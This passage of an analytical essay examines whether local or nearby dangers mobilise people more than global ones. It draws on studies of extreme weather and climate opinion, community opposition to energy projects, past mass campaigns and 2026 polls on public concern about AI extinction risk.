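She and two colleagues tested the difference with two decks of 50 cards. Every card in one deck paid $9. In the other, 45 cards paid $10 and five paid nothing, so the average was also $9. Of the people who learned about the decks by drawing cards, 24% preferred the one that always paid $9, compared with 72% of those who saw pie charts of the contents instead. The five cards that paid nothing put off people who had drawn from the deck much less than people who had seen the chart.

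So experience makes people less cautious about a rare danger most of the time, and more cautious just after it has struck. Weber's explanation is that people keep updating their impressions and give recent events the most weight. In an invented example, a woman's sense of her yearly flood risk is a mix of last year's impression and what happened this year, where a flood counts as 1 and a dry year as 0:

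new impression = 0.7 × old impression + 0.3 × this year

If she starts at zero, her first flood raises her impression to 30%. It falls to about 10% after three dry years, 5% after five and less than 1% after ten. If the true risk is 5% a year, she overestimates it for about five years and then underestimates it.

In 2006 Weber thought that few people in most regions had yet noticed serious harm from global warming. She called the lack of concern "ultimately self-corrective" because mounting damage would teach people to take warming seriously, though perhaps too late. She adds in a footnote that this would happen only if the public saw the disaster as a result of global warming.

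### Weather as a natural experiment

Researchers use natural experiments to study how extreme weather affects people's political views and votes. Whether a heatwave comes the week before a survey interview or the week after has nothing to do with the respondent's politics, so comparing the two groups is almost like comparing groups in an experiment. Location is less random than timing, since people who choose to live in wooded hills may differ from people who live in cities. The better studies deal with this by following the same places or people over time.

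Asking people what they have experienced is less reliable. *Floods and public perceptions of climate change* (Alkon, 2026) found that concern about climate change was 17.4 percentage points higher among people worldwide who had experienced a flood in the past five years than among those who had not. But people who already worry about climate change are more likely to think they have experienced its effects, according to *How will climate change shape climate opinion?* (Howe, Marlon and colleagues, 2019), a review of 73 papers. Of the 32 papers that used people's own accounts, 27 found a link between experience and opinion. Results were much more mixed when researchers used weather records, and the few studies that tracked opinions over time generally found little or no effect.

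Howe and colleagues give several reasons why the results conflict. Some studies used the temperature on the day of the interview, while others used the trend over ten years. The outcomes they measured ranged from noticing warmer summers to supporting a carbon policy. Hot weather had an effect more often than rain did. Some researchers knew people's addresses, but others knew only which state they lived in, and a state can include both flooded and dry towns. The weather may also affect who answers, since one American study found that wealthier people were overrepresented in surveys on warmer days.

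Neighbours also experience the same weather. If 10,000 people answer a survey while one heatwave covers half the country, the researchers have observed only one heatwave. An analysis that treats the responses as 10,000 independent cases can mistake a coincidence for an effect of the heat.

### How large the effects are

California has some of the best evidence, because its residents vote directly on ballot measures. *Wildfire Exposure Increases Pro-Environment Voting within Democratic but Not Republican Areas* (Hazlett and Mildenberger, 2020) uses the timing of wildfires to study votes on climate-related measures that would cost people money. Support rose by 5 to 6 percentage points among people within 5 kilometres of a recent fire. The effect shrank with distance and was close to zero beyond 15 kilometres.

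This result supports the idea that closeness matters, and it is based on real votes instead of stated intentions. People 20 kilometres from a fire probably saw the same news reports, but they did not vote differently. But those living nearest may also have evacuated or lost property, so the result does not separate the effect of feeling close to a danger from the effect of being harmed by it.

The effect on a statewide result is much smaller, because few voters live that close to a fire. If 3% of voters did, an extra 5.5 points among them would add less than 0.2 points to the statewide total. Living near a fire also made almost no difference in Republican areas, so nearly all of the increase was in areas that vote Democratic.

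Hoffmann, Muttarak and colleagues (2022), in *Climate change experiences raise environmental concerns and promote Green voting*, combined weather records with opinion surveys from 34 European countries and European Parliament election results from 28. They compared each region with itself over time and removed changes common to all regions. They measured concern as the share of people who named the environment as one of the two most important issues facing their country, which reflects how prominent the issue was more than how worried people were.

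According to the working-paper version, *Voting for Tomorrow* (2021), a one-standard-deviation increase in the previous year's unusual warmth raised this share by 0.9 percentage points and the Green vote by 0.3 points. One extra day of unusual heat per month raised them by 0.8 and 0.7 points respectively. The Greens' share of seats in the European Parliament grew by 6 points between 2005 and 2019, and unusually warm weather can explain only a small part of that growth.

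Heat had no significant effect in the hot Mediterranean regions, where people may be used to it or have air conditioning. The effect was also weaker in poorer regions. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that extreme weather increases support for climate action only when economic conditions are good, which fits the idea that money worries compete for people's attention. But many of Europe's hottest regions are also among its poorer ones, so it is hard to separate the effects of income and climate.

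A 2026 study by Omid Ghasemi and others at UNSW compared Australian postcodes hit by floods, cyclones, severe storms or hail with similar postcodes that were not. Support for Labor and the Greens, the parties with stronger climate policies, rose slightly when a disaster came shortly before a federal election, according to *Disaster can sway votes but won't deliver climate action, study shows* (Darnell, 2026). Ghasemi calls the rise "a nudge, not a shift" but thinks it could decide a close race.

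Some voters may have been punishing the government for how it handled the disaster rather than thinking about the climate, since the conservative coalition governed Australia for most of the years studied, 2013 to 2022. The timing also suggests that changes in people's beliefs about climate change did not cause the shift in votes. In surveys of more than 8,000 people, belief in human-caused climate change was slightly higher four to twelve months after a disaster, but not in the first three months, when the effect on voting was strongest.

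Even a very severe disaster may not measurably change attitudes to climate change. Magnus Bergquist and colleagues at the University of Gothenburg measured Americans' attitudes before and after Hurricane Helene, which devastated parts of the south-eastern United States in 2024. According to a release carried by the science news service idw, concern about climate change and support for climate policy stayed the same, even among people exposed to the hurricane. The number planning to vote for politicians who favour stricter climate policies did not rise either. Bergquist cautions that the results are group averages after one hurricane, so some individuals may have changed their minds.

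### How quickly they fade

Weber's account predicts that the effects of a disaster will fade as quieter years follow, and most of the evidence supports this. In Australia, the link between disasters and voting disappeared after about four months. The effects in Europe seem to last longer. The table shows how much concern and Green voting rose, in standard deviations, for each standard deviation of extra heat over different periods.

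| Period of heat before the survey or election | Concern | Green voting |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 24 months | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 48 months | 0.09 | 0.08 |

The longer periods include the most recent year, so the last row probably overstates the influence of heat from four years ago.

Sansone (2026), in *Come Rain or Shine*, measured the decline more precisely by comparing the same British people's answers at different times. People scored about 1.7 points higher on a 100-point scale of climate beliefs, or 3% of the average score, when their interview happened to fall within 30 days of extreme heat in their neighbourhood. Heat that lasted three days or more had a larger effect than a single hot day. The increase faded within two to three months. *The link between exposure to extreme weather events, climate change belief and pro-environmental behaviour*, which followed 35,678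 people in the UK, also found stronger belief after a recent heatwave or a nearby flood.

Sansone found that people became more concerned about the climate over about six years, but the concern of those who had lived through the most hot spells rose about 2 points less than that of comparable people who had lived through none. The gap was widest among homeowners and people who were already concerned. Sansone suggests that those with the most to lose may play down the danger to protect themselves from anxiety. Ben Newell, who worked on the Australian study, offers a simpler explanation, that gradual changes have so little effect because people judge what is normal by the last few years.

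Sansone's long-run finding is less certain than the short-run one. Before statistical adjustments, beliefs rose by 5.4 points among people with no hot spells and 5.3 among those with the most, so the 2-point gap appears only after the adjustments. The Brexit referendum also took place during the study period and may have affected some areas more than others. We can be more confident that repeated heat did not increase concern than that it reduced it.

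### Linking the weather to the climate

A flood makes climate change feel closer only to people who think the two are connected. Someone who blames a blocked drain or a badly run dam may see the flood as a nearby danger and still see climate change as far away. According to Pew Research Center (2026), majorities of Americans say extreme weather in their country has become more frequent and more severe. But Anthony Leiserowitz, who directs the Yale climate communication programme, told Inside Climate News that most people do not connect a particular flood or fire to climate change on their own (*Many People Aren't Connecting the Dots Between Climate Change and Extreme Weather*).

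The largest study of this link is *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world* (Cologna, Meiler and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 71,922 people in 68 countries. Respondents rated how much climate change had increased the impact of floods, heatwaves, heavy storms, wildfires, heavy rain and droughts in their country, and how much they supported five climate policies, such as higher taxes on fossil fuels. The researchers also estimated the share of each country's population affected by seven kinds of extreme weather over the past few decades.

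People who blamed climate change for extreme weather were more supportive of climate policy. For five of the seven kinds of extreme weather, support was unrelated to how exposed a country was. Support was higher in countries more exposed to wildfires and lower in those more exposed to heavy rain, but both relationships disappeared when Cologna and colleagues accounted for the countries' size and how many of their people believed in climate change.

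However, this comparison is biased against finding an effect of experience. The researchers knew which country each person lived in but not whether a flood had ever reached that person's home. Almost every country had widespread exposure to heatwaves and heavy rain, which left few differences to compare. By contrast, the same questionnaire measured each person's attribution and policy support. Cologna and colleagues acknowledge that the influence could run the other way, since supporters of climate policy may be quicker to blame climate change for bad weather.

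Exposure to heatwaves and tropical cyclones was more closely related to support for climate policy among people who blamed climate change for extreme weather. For floods, droughts and wildfires, the relationship was stronger among people who did not blame climate change much, which would be unexpected if experience worked only through attribution. Cologna and colleagues suggest that people who blame climate change may already support climate policy strongly, whether or not they have been exposed to such events. A British study that Howe and colleagues reviewed is closer to Weber's condition because it looked at people who had been through a flood themselves. They were more likely to see climate change as a threat, and this made them more willing to limit it if they blamed the flood on climate change.

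Attribution could also explain the party difference in California, because people in Democratic areas are more likely to believe in climate change and so to see a wildfire as a reason to vote for climate measures. Sansone's British results fit this explanation less well. Extreme heat changed beliefs most among people who followed right-leaning media and hardly changed them among left-leaning people. The two findings may be compatible, since people who are already convinced can't become much more so but can still decide to pay for a policy. The British estimates of the differences between groups are also imprecise. For example, the increase among supporters of right-wing parties was not significant at the 5% level.

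Differences between world regions suggest that people don't judge the threat by experience alone. AlphaGalileo's *Extreme weather shapes climate change perceptions worldwide* reports that more than four in ten people in Oceania said they had been through an extreme event in the past five years, the highest share of any region. But South Americans were the most likely to call climate change a very serious threat, at nearly three-quarters. Media coverage and political leadership probably influence how people interpret what happens to them.

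### Waiting for a disaster

These results give campaigners little reason to wait for a disaster to mobilise people. A flood may help a campaign at a vote or hearing a few weeks later, but may not help at one held the following year. Governments do not seem to respond much either. According to the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Sam Rowan found that disasters and unusual temperatures did not lead to climate policy reforms at any level of government worldwide. Roman Hoffmann, who led the European study, told his research institute, IIASA, that exposure to disasters is not the ideal way to raise concern, and that education and communication could fill the "experience gap". The message experiments had weak results, so it is hard to count on education and communication to do this.

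People who have just been through a flood may also have more urgent things to do than campaign, such as repairing the house and dealing with the insurer. Weber describes a tendency she calls the single action bias, in which people take one step against a danger, feel less worried and stop. Farmers who were concerned about global warming in the early 1990s changed how they farmed, changed how they priced their crops or lobbied the government, but hardly ever did more than one of these. If flood victims behave the same way, they may buy flood barriers instead of joining a campaign. However, one step may sometimes be enough. For example, a farmer who can store grain may have less need for crop insurance.

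Evidence on what people do after a disaster, apart from voting, is thin. Howe and colleagues found no study that had measured actual changes in behaviour. The Australian researchers have since found that households in affected postcodes were hardly more likely to install rooftop solar panels. Sansone cites *Do Flood and Heatwave Experiences Shape Climate Opinion?* (Lohmann and Kontoleon, 2023), which covers England and Wales, as evidence that such events affect stated concern more than behaviour.

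None of these studies measured attendance at protests or hearings. Voting is a political act, but it is private, and someone already at the polling station can support a climate measure without extra effort. Cologna and colleagues cite a study in which 45% of Australian adults who had directly experienced wildfires increased their individual climate activism. This finding is more relevant to mobilisation, but the figure alone does not show how many would have become more active anyway.

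A disaster may also mobilise people who live nowhere near it, and most of these methods would not detect that. Suppose news of a fire raised the share of people in climate campaigns from 2% to 3% across the country. A comparison of burned and unburned districts would show no effect, because participation had risen equally in both. Hoffmann and colleagues mention that the school strikes and Extinction Rebellion grew during Europe's hottest years on record. Their method removes any increase common to the whole continent, so it cannot show whether the heat contributed to those movements. The same problem would make it hard to judge whether a serious AI accident had mobilised people, since most would hear about it on the news.

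## Local and global campaigns compared

The best study of whether nearby dangers mobilise people found that they usually don't. The fourth claim, that local campaigns draw more people than global ones because the danger is closer, relies on the opposite assumption.

### Twenty communities near a risky project

Between 2006 and 2011 the sociologist Doug McAdam and his colleague Hilary Boudet studied 20 American communities where companies wanted to build large energy projects. The Environmental Protection Agency regarded these projects as significant environmental risks and required a formal review, so residents had public notice of the danger. McAdam and Boudet chose communities that faced such a project, whether or not anyone there had objected to it.

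McAdam, in *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success*, reports 28 protests across the 20 communities studied, but 24 of the protests took place in one community. In almost a third of the communities, people came to welcome the project because it promised jobs and business. McAdam counts only one opposition movement, which was short-lived and tame. The book about the study, *Putting Social Movements in their Place* (2012), describes the overall level of opposition as "very low".

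The count depends on what qualifies as a movement. *To Act or Not to Act*, an article that also covers 20 communities facing large energy projects, finds movements in 10 of them, probably because it uses a looser definition. McAdam counts a campaign as a movement only if it goes at least partly beyond official channels such as letters and hearings, so Plainfield, with its crowded town hall and its referendum, might not qualify. If mobilisation includes going to hearings, the higher count is probably the better measure.

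Twenty communities are also too few to estimate the rate of mobilisation precisely. If they were a random sample of communities close to risky projects, one movement in 20 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 25%, and 10 in 20 with a rate between 27% and 73%. By either count, many such communities do not mobilise.

The study also raises a problem for the rival explanation that people mobilise when they have a clear target. Each community faced a specific proposal that officials could refuse, as Plainfield did, so neither nearness nor a clear target was enough to bring people out.

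A defender of the distance explanation can reply that mobilisation depends on how far away a danger feels. Residents who trusted the engineers may have thought an accident very unlikely, even though it would have happened a mile from their homes. This is compatible with McAdam's conclusion that objective threats predict movements poorly, and that people act on threats they have come to perceive together. But if so, physical nearness explains little, and the defender still has to explain why only some communities saw a threat, while others saw a source of jobs.

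Money, skills and connections may partly explain why people mobilise. Boudet's 2010 thesis, *Contentious politics in liquefied natural gas facility siting*, compares 13 proposals for gas terminals, 11 of them chosen at random. Communities with more resources mobilised whatever the threat. In those with fewer, mobilisation depended more on how serious the threat was and whether the political situation gave opponents an opportunity. Thirteen cases can only suggest a pattern, but resources should have made less difference if nearness were the main cause.

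#### An experiment in which everyone was equally close

McAdam also describes an experiment by William Gamson, Bruce Fireman and Steven Rytina, published in 1982, in which all the participants were equally close to the problem. The researchers paid 33 groups to discuss "community standards" on video. The groups discussed an oil company that was taking a petrol station away from its owner on moral grounds. The person running the session pressed participants harder and harder to speak in favour of the company, until they could see that the company meant to use the recordings in court.

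Slightly fewer than half of the groups resisted. According to McAdam, group members had to agree that they were seeing an injustice, and then feel enough of a bond to act together. Most protest movements grow inside existing groups, so they don't have to build that bond from nothing, as a new organisation would. In Montgomery, Alabama, for example, ministers persuaded their congregations that staying off the segregated buses was part of their Christian duty.

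### Love Canal and the places nobody remembers

People who think local danger reliably causes protest often have a case like Love Canal in mind. In the 1940s and early 1950s the Hooker Chemical Company buried about 21,000 tons of chemical waste in an abandoned canal in Niagara Falls, New York. It then sold the land to the school board for a dollar, and a school and hundreds of houses went up on and around the site. In the late 1970s newspaper reports and state tests revealed that chemicals were seeping into basements. Lois Gibbs, whose often-ill son attended the school, went door to door with a petition and came to lead a homeowners' association. After two years of protests, during which residents briefly held two federal officials hostage, the government agreed to pay for hundreds of families to move. In December 1980 Congress created the Superfund programme to clean up such sites.

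Love Canal shows that people can live next to a serious danger for decades without protesting. Residents had lived beside the waste for more than 20 years before they organised. Their distance from the canal had not changed, but by 1978 they knew what was in it, had begun to compare their illnesses and had someone to organise them. The danger probably also felt more likely, and therefore less distant, so the case does not rule out an effect of felt distance.

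Love Canal is famous because its residents fought. Many other American communities lived near buried waste, but few people can name one that didn't protest. Someone who studies only places that protested will find a nearby threat in most of them and may conclude that nearby threats cause protest. Researchers call choosing cases by their outcome "selection on the dependent variable". To test whether nearby threats cause protest, a study also has to count the threatened places that didn't protest.

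Even very large collections of cases can have this problem. *Movements Shaping Climate Futures* (2020) maps 649 cases in which people resisted energy projects. It helps compare the outcomes of those projects, but it cannot show how often people resist, because it leaves out projects that nobody opposed. Reports of packed hearings on data centres call for the same caution.

In the 649 cases, wind farms, dams and other low-carbon projects provoked as much conflict as fossil fuel projects did. Nearness can therefore mobilise people against projects that would help limit climate change.

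#### Most protests are local, but most local disputes are quiet

Most protest concerns local matters. The chapter *From Not in My Backyard to Not in Anyone's Backyard* (McAdam and Boudet, 2012) cites a study of protest events in Chicago between 1970 and 2000. Only 6% of the events had a national focus, and nearly three-quarters were about the city or a neighbourhood.

These figures are compatible with the quiet energy communities, because there are far more local disputes than national ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a city has 1,000 local disputes in a decade and there are 10 national issues. If 5% of the local disputes and 40% of the national issues lead to a protest in the city, there will be 50 local protests and four national ones. About 93% of the protests are then local, although each national issue was eight times as likely to lead to one. A count of protests therefore cannot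 show whether people respond more readily to a local danger than to a global one.

### How a local fight spreads

Some local campaigns grow until most participants live far from the original site. One example is opposition to liquefied natural gas in the United States. Companies cool the gas into a liquid so that ships can carry it, and a terminal at the destination warms it back into gas. According to Boudet's thesis, companies proposed more than 50 import terminals after 2000, but only five were operating by 2010.

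Boudet (2011), in *From NIMBY to NIABY*, examines when residents move from "not in my backyard" to "not in anyone's backyard". Opposition became regional on the Gulf and West Coasts but not in the Northeast. Boudet draws attention to four processes:

- **Frame bridging:** campaigners link their own complaint to a wider one, such as the health of a whole fishery.
- **Relational diffusion:** ideas and tactics spread between people who already know each other.
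- **Brokerage:** a person or group puts separate campaigns in touch.
- **Certification:** a respected authority publicly recognises the cause.

None of these requires the danger to come nearer to anyone. The Gulf Coast dispute was about a technology several companies wanted to use. An "open-loop" terminal warms the gas with seawater, and MarineLink's *ConocoPhillips Set on LNG Pans* (2006) reports that one proposed off Louisiana would have used 100 to 200 million gallons a day. Critics feared this would harm fish throughout the area. In May 2006 Governor Kathleen Blanco vetoed the terminal and, according to MarineLink, said she would support only a different system with negligible effects on marine life. That condition also applied to other offshore terminals, including one planned about 50 miles from the coast.

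People in the Northeast did oppose LNG terminals. Residents of Harpswell, a small town in Maine, rejected one by 55% to 45%, although the governor supported it and it would have brought 50 permanent jobs and $8 million in government revenue. Oil & Gas Journal's *Public resistance narrowing LNG options in North America* attributes the vote mainly to the project's size and the town's fisheries. Towns in the Northeast therefore failed to join forces for reasons that had little to do with whether residents felt threatened.

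A similar campaign took place in West Germany in the 1970s, when farmers, winegrowers, clergy and students occupied the site of a planned nuclear power station near the village of Wyhl. Officials dismissed them as backward-looking locals, but the protest attracted wide public attention, according to the American Social Science Research Council. The power station was never finished, and Wyhl became a model for anti-nuclear campaigners elsewhere in the country.

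Boudet's thesis gives reason to be cautious about crediting such victories to protest. Mobilisation was sufficient for a project to fail, but projects also failed where nobody had mobilised. Few of the 50 proposals ever operated, so campaigners could easily take credit for decisions that investors would have made anyway.

### Why American climate activism was weak

In 2017 McAdam asked why so few Americans protested about climate change when so many worried about it. His article gives three main reasons. The issue reached the public as cooperation between the political parties was breaking down. The organisations that took it up were not suited to grassroots work. And climate change is so diffuse that campaigners struggled to describe it in a way that would move people.

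The second reason is the easiest to check. The country had more than 400 formal climate organisations, according to a Stanford News interview with McAdam, *Stanford sociologist attempts to explain puzzling lack of grassroots climate change activism*. He said they mostly lobbied and educated the public. A lobbying organisation needs experts and donors, and can do its work without asking supporters to attend anything.

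In the same interview, McAdam does appeal to distance, saying that people mistakenly place the effects of climate change far in the future and find this reassuring. According to the Stanford Daily's *Sociology professor sheds light on reasons for lack of grassroots climate change* (2017), he argues that mobilisation requires people to feel personally threatened and, at the same time, to hope that joining a movement will make a difference. This hope is close to collective efficacy, and a message that only makes the danger feel nearer does nothing to create it.

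In the interview, McAdam lists distance in time as one of four obstacles, along with organised denial of climate change, gridlock in Congress and the lack of any group that "owns" the issue. He compares climate change with police violence, which most African Americans regard as their concern. One could call this social closeness, since members of the group see the victims as people like themselves. But the group also has its own churches, leaders and newspapers, and these help people organise whether or not they change how close the danger feels.

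McAdam's account of civil rights movements gives another reason to doubt that immediacy matters most. He points out that the threats disadvantaged groups face every day to their safety and income rarely set off a movement. Such groups tend to rise up when political changes make their opponents weaker or more willing to listen. If so, people can live with a close danger for generations and act only when they have a chance of winning. McAdam warns, however, that selection on the outcome affects this theory as well, because many political openings lead to no movement.

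### The climate strikes

Shortly after McAdam's article, climate change did produce mass protest. On August 20, 2018, the 15-year-old Greta Thunberg sat down outside the Swedish parliament instead of going to school. *Climate activism and its effects* (Fisher and Nasrin, 2020) describes how digital technology helped the school strikes spread. More than a million people took part in the first global strike in March 2019, and an estimated 7.6 million in September.

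The September figure comes from the climate campaign group 350.org, which announced it in *7.6 million people demand action after week of climate strikes* (2019). It covers the whole week from September 20 to 27, so people who went to two events may have been counted twice. Even a much lower total would make the strikes one of the largest coordinated protests ever held.

Germany had one of the biggest turnouts, at 1.4 million by the organisers' count, or about 1.7% of the population. The several hundred people in Plainfield's town hall were perhaps 3% to 5% of the town's voters, judging by turnout in its referendum. This well-attended local meeting therefore drew at most about three times the share of people that a protest about a global danger drew in Germany at its height, and Plainfield was unusually active.

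The strikes might still fit the distance explanation if climate change came to feel much closer in 2018, and there are some reasons to think it did. Europe had a very hot summer that year, and in October the UN's climate panel published a report on 1.5 degrees of warming, which campaigners summed up as "twelve years" to act. But what happened next is harder to explain this way.

| Strike | People taking part in Germany |
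|---|---|
| September 2019 | 1.4 million |
| September 2022 | 280,000 |
| March 2023 | 220,000 |
| September 2025 | 50,000 |
| November 2026 | Several tens of thousands |

The first three figures come from the organisers, according to *Weniger Proteste fürs Klima* in the German newspaper taz. The 2025 figure is from *Le calme après la tempête* in the French-language magazine Le Taurillon, and the last is the organisers' estimate, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Aufruf zum "Klimastreik"* (2026). Turnout at the German strikes fell by about 96% between 2019 and 2025. Over the same period, the share of people worldwide who called climate change a very serious threat to their country barely changed in the Lloyd's Register Foundation polls. Concern did fall in some rich countries, but far less steeply than turnout.

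Meanwhile, the harm became more local. Heat killed about 16,000 people in Germany by early September 2026, compared with 2,200 in the whole period covered for 2025, according to Robert Koch Institute estimates in the Rhein-Zeitung's *Zahlen bis Anfang September* (2026). That was the highest figure for at least ten years, followed by 9,200 in 2018 and 7,300 in 2019, the years when the strikes began and peaked. The much deadlier summer of 2026 did not bring mass protests, so those two years alone are weak evidence that deadly heat does. The November strike came about three months after the last heatwave, by which time most effects of extreme weather on opinion have faded.

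That strike, on November 13, drew 3,000 people in Hamburg, which the organisers celebrated as a success. taz's *Klimastreiks in Hamburg und Bremen* (2026) reports just over 200 in Bremen, where 3,500 had come in 2023. In Berlin the police estimated 700, most of them middle-aged. A young protester there told taz, in *Weltklimakonferenz 2026* (2026), that many of her generation had given up hope. A Bremen teacher said her pupils now went only to the separate "Gen Z" protests. She suspected they no longer believed peaceful climate rallies achieved anything.

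A week later, those youth protests drew about 87,000 people across Germany by the organisers' count (Report, *Youth protests draw 87,000 across Germany*, 2026). The protesters demanded better education, different climate policies and a fairer sharing of burdens between generations, and objected to the government's plans for military service. Military service is much closer to a 17-year-old than the climate of 2080, and that may be part of the protests' appeal, as the distance explanation would predict. But schools and education budgets were just as close in 2019, when the same age group marched for the climate.

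Competition for attention fits the decline better. Le Taurillon reports that 63% of Germans considered protecting the climate more urgent than economic growth in 2019, but only 14% did by 2025. A member of Extinction Rebellion told the magazine that his politically active friends had not changed their minds about the climate but had no time or energy left for it. The strikes also lacked a visible win. People who fight a power station find out whether it gets built, but Fisher and Nasrin note that the effect of protests like the strikes on emissions is hard to measure.

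Some activists have responded by looking for nearer targets. Tadzio Müller, a veteran of the German climate movement, told taz that the strikers' money and energy would achieve more in specific political fights, such as the one over extending a Berlin motorway. At the Hamburg strike in 2026, the hosts directed people to a campaign stall against another motorway. A motorway project is close to home, but a government can also stop it by reversing a single decision, so its appeal to activists does not show that closeness is what draws them.

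### Global dangers that did mobilise people

Three earlier campaigns also show that people will act on dangers that reach far beyond their own town. The campaigns differed in how close the danger was and how many people joined street protests.

#### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 the American arms researcher Randall Forsberg proposed a nuclear freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. The idea spread through churches, doctors' groups, older peace organisations and New England town meetings. On June 12, 1982, about a million people rallied for disarmament in New York, almost as many as joined the first global climate strike worldwide. Later that year, voters backed the freeze in most of the states that held referendums on it.

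The nuclear freeze campaign had nearly everything climate campaigners lacked. People could picture the harm from photographs of Hiroshima. Campaigners had an opponent in President Ronald Reagan, who was building up the American arsenal, and they could state their demand in one sentence. McAdam includes the freeze among the movements that researchers have attributed to changes in political opportunity.

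Nuclear war would have been a global catastrophe, but it did not necessarily feel distant. Many Europeans over 45 remembered air raids, and Americans of the same generation had practised hiding under school desks or had lived through the Cuban missile crisis. A missile could arrive within half an hour. For people with those memories, the threat was not remote, so their support for the nuclear freeze is consistent with the claim that distant risks mobilise people less.

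This reply is partly right, but memories of bombing cannot explain the timing. They were fresher in 1970, when there was much less protest against nuclear weapons than in 1982. American cities also had not been through anything like the bombing of London or Hamburg. A better version of the reply is that war seemed more likely in the early 1980s, as relations with the Soviet Union worsened and officials talked about surviving a nuclear exchange. How likely a risk feels is one dimension of its distance, so this may well have helped the freeze campaign. But the same political changes also gave the campaign its opponent and its demand, and the history offers no way to separate these influences.

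#### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Many Americans stopped buying spray cans, and the US government banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production.

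People responded to the damage to the ozone layer even though the danger was distant in place and time. The "hole" was over Antarctica, and much of the expected harm was decades away. But the hole was easy to picture, and people perhaps felt personally at risk because anyone could imagine getting skin cancer. A few chemical companies made most of the gases responsible, and campaigners wanted them to stop.

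The ozone campaign is a weaker example of mobilisation. Environmental groups lobbied and wrote letters, but the best-known public response was a private one, buying a different deodorant, which required so little that people had hardly any reason to free-ride. Giving up fossil fuels is much harder than giving up spray cans, so the campaign's success does not mean that an equally vivid image would have produced the same result for the climate.

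#### Genetically modified crops

Genetically modified (GM) crops reached European markets in 1996, after years of little public attention. Over the next three years, opposition grew in nearly every European Union (EU) country. In Britain, it rose from about a third of people to about half. Supermarkets took GM ingredients out of their products, and the EU stopped approving new GM crops for several years.

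Farmers, consumer groups, religious groups and environmental organisations joined the campaign against GM food. They had a recognisable opponent in the American company Monsanto, and they asked shops and governments to keep GM food out. The crops had not caused any disaster, but the British government had just admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably killed people who ate beef. That crisis was unrelated to genetic modification, but it gave people a vivid reason to distrust official assurances about food.

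GM food was close to people in one sense and distant in another, because people ate it but the harm was hypothetical. The campaign against it suggests that seeing a danger as uncertain is not enough to stop people from acting. It also shows that a campaign can succeed without a mass movement, since the protests were mostly small and relied on stunts, damaging crops and putting pressure on shops.

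### Cases and features

The table compares these cases with the energy communities and with American climate activism before the strikes. The ratings are rough judgements. The famous campaigns are included because people remember them, which is again selection on the outcome, and campaigns with the same features may have failed without leaving much trace. The 19 quiet communities are the most useful comparison because they had a nearby danger, an opponent and a simple demand but held only four protests.

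| Case | Danger close? | Vivid harm | Clear opponent | Simple demand | Existing networks | Public response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love Canal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some | Two years of protest |
| 19 quiet energy communities | In place | Varied | Yes | Yes | Varied | Four protests in all |
| Nuclear freeze | For many | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong | About a million at one rally |
| Ozone layer | Mostly not | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some | Mainly consumer choices |
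| GM crops in Europe | In place, but uncertain | Borrowed from mad cow disease | Yes | Yes | Strong | Small protests, pressure on shops |
| US climate activism before 2018 | Opinions differed | Sometimes | Rarely | No | Weak | Mainly lobbying |
| Climate strikes, 2019 | Opinions differed | Sometimes | Governments | Simple action, broad demand | Schools | Millions, then a steep decline |

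## Surveys and message tests on AI risk

Most Americans say they worry that AI could threaten human survival. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll from late September, 38% were very concerned and another 35% somewhat concerned. But few voters rank AI among the issues that matter most to them. Trippenbach and colleagues think campaigners can close this gap by talking about jobs and children instead of extinction, much as climate campaigners have long been told to talk about local floods.

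### How many people expect a catastrophe

The share of people who think AI will destroy humanity depends heavily on the question. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Politico's mid-September poll of 2,064 adults offered several levels of risk, and 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one (The Blaze, 2026, *Most think AI could do this to humanity*). Earlier in the year, YouGov had asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without singling out AI.

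| Poll in 2026 | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, around March | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| Jain, May to June | Likely that AI will drive humanity extinct | 27% |
| Politico, September | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University, September | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could truthfully give the last answer but not the second. The higher figures may also partly reflect recent news. Shortly before the two September surveys, current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic warned that AI could kill everyone, and its chief executive called for a slowdown.

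According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of American liberals were worried about this outcome in 2023 and 61% in 2026. Among conservatives the share hardly changed, from 45% to 44%. Concern about AI may be starting to follow politics, as concern about climate change does, but the gap between left and right is still much smaller. In the Politico poll, 72% of people on the left and 61% on the right saw at least a moderate risk. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that views on AI did not closely follow party.

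When Quinnipiac University asked Americans which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing harm on their own. A campaign about rogue AI therefore addresses the less common worry.

### Concern without salience

Only 6% of the voters in Jain's survey named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely and still left AI out of their top two. Since 27% thought it likely, only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and gave AI priority. This makes it possible to compare those who expect extinction with everyone else:

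- Expect extinction: 2 of 27, or about 7%, put AI in their top two.
- Do not expect it: 4 of 73, or about 5%, put AI in their top two.

Both shares are approximate because of rounding, but the two groups barely differ. This suggests that people don't automatically give a danger much higher priority when they think it is more likely. Some of those who said AI was likely to end humanity may have answered without much thought, since a survey answer has no consequences for them. Others may believe it but see nothing that they or their representatives could do about it.

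In Jain's explanation, which is based on distance, AI's dangers stay theoretical until voters see the effects in their own lives. As evidence, The Argument's staff note that voters oppose banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. This fits Jain's explanation, but most voters work in neither industry. They may have heard more about job losses there, which would make the danger more familiar but no closer to them.

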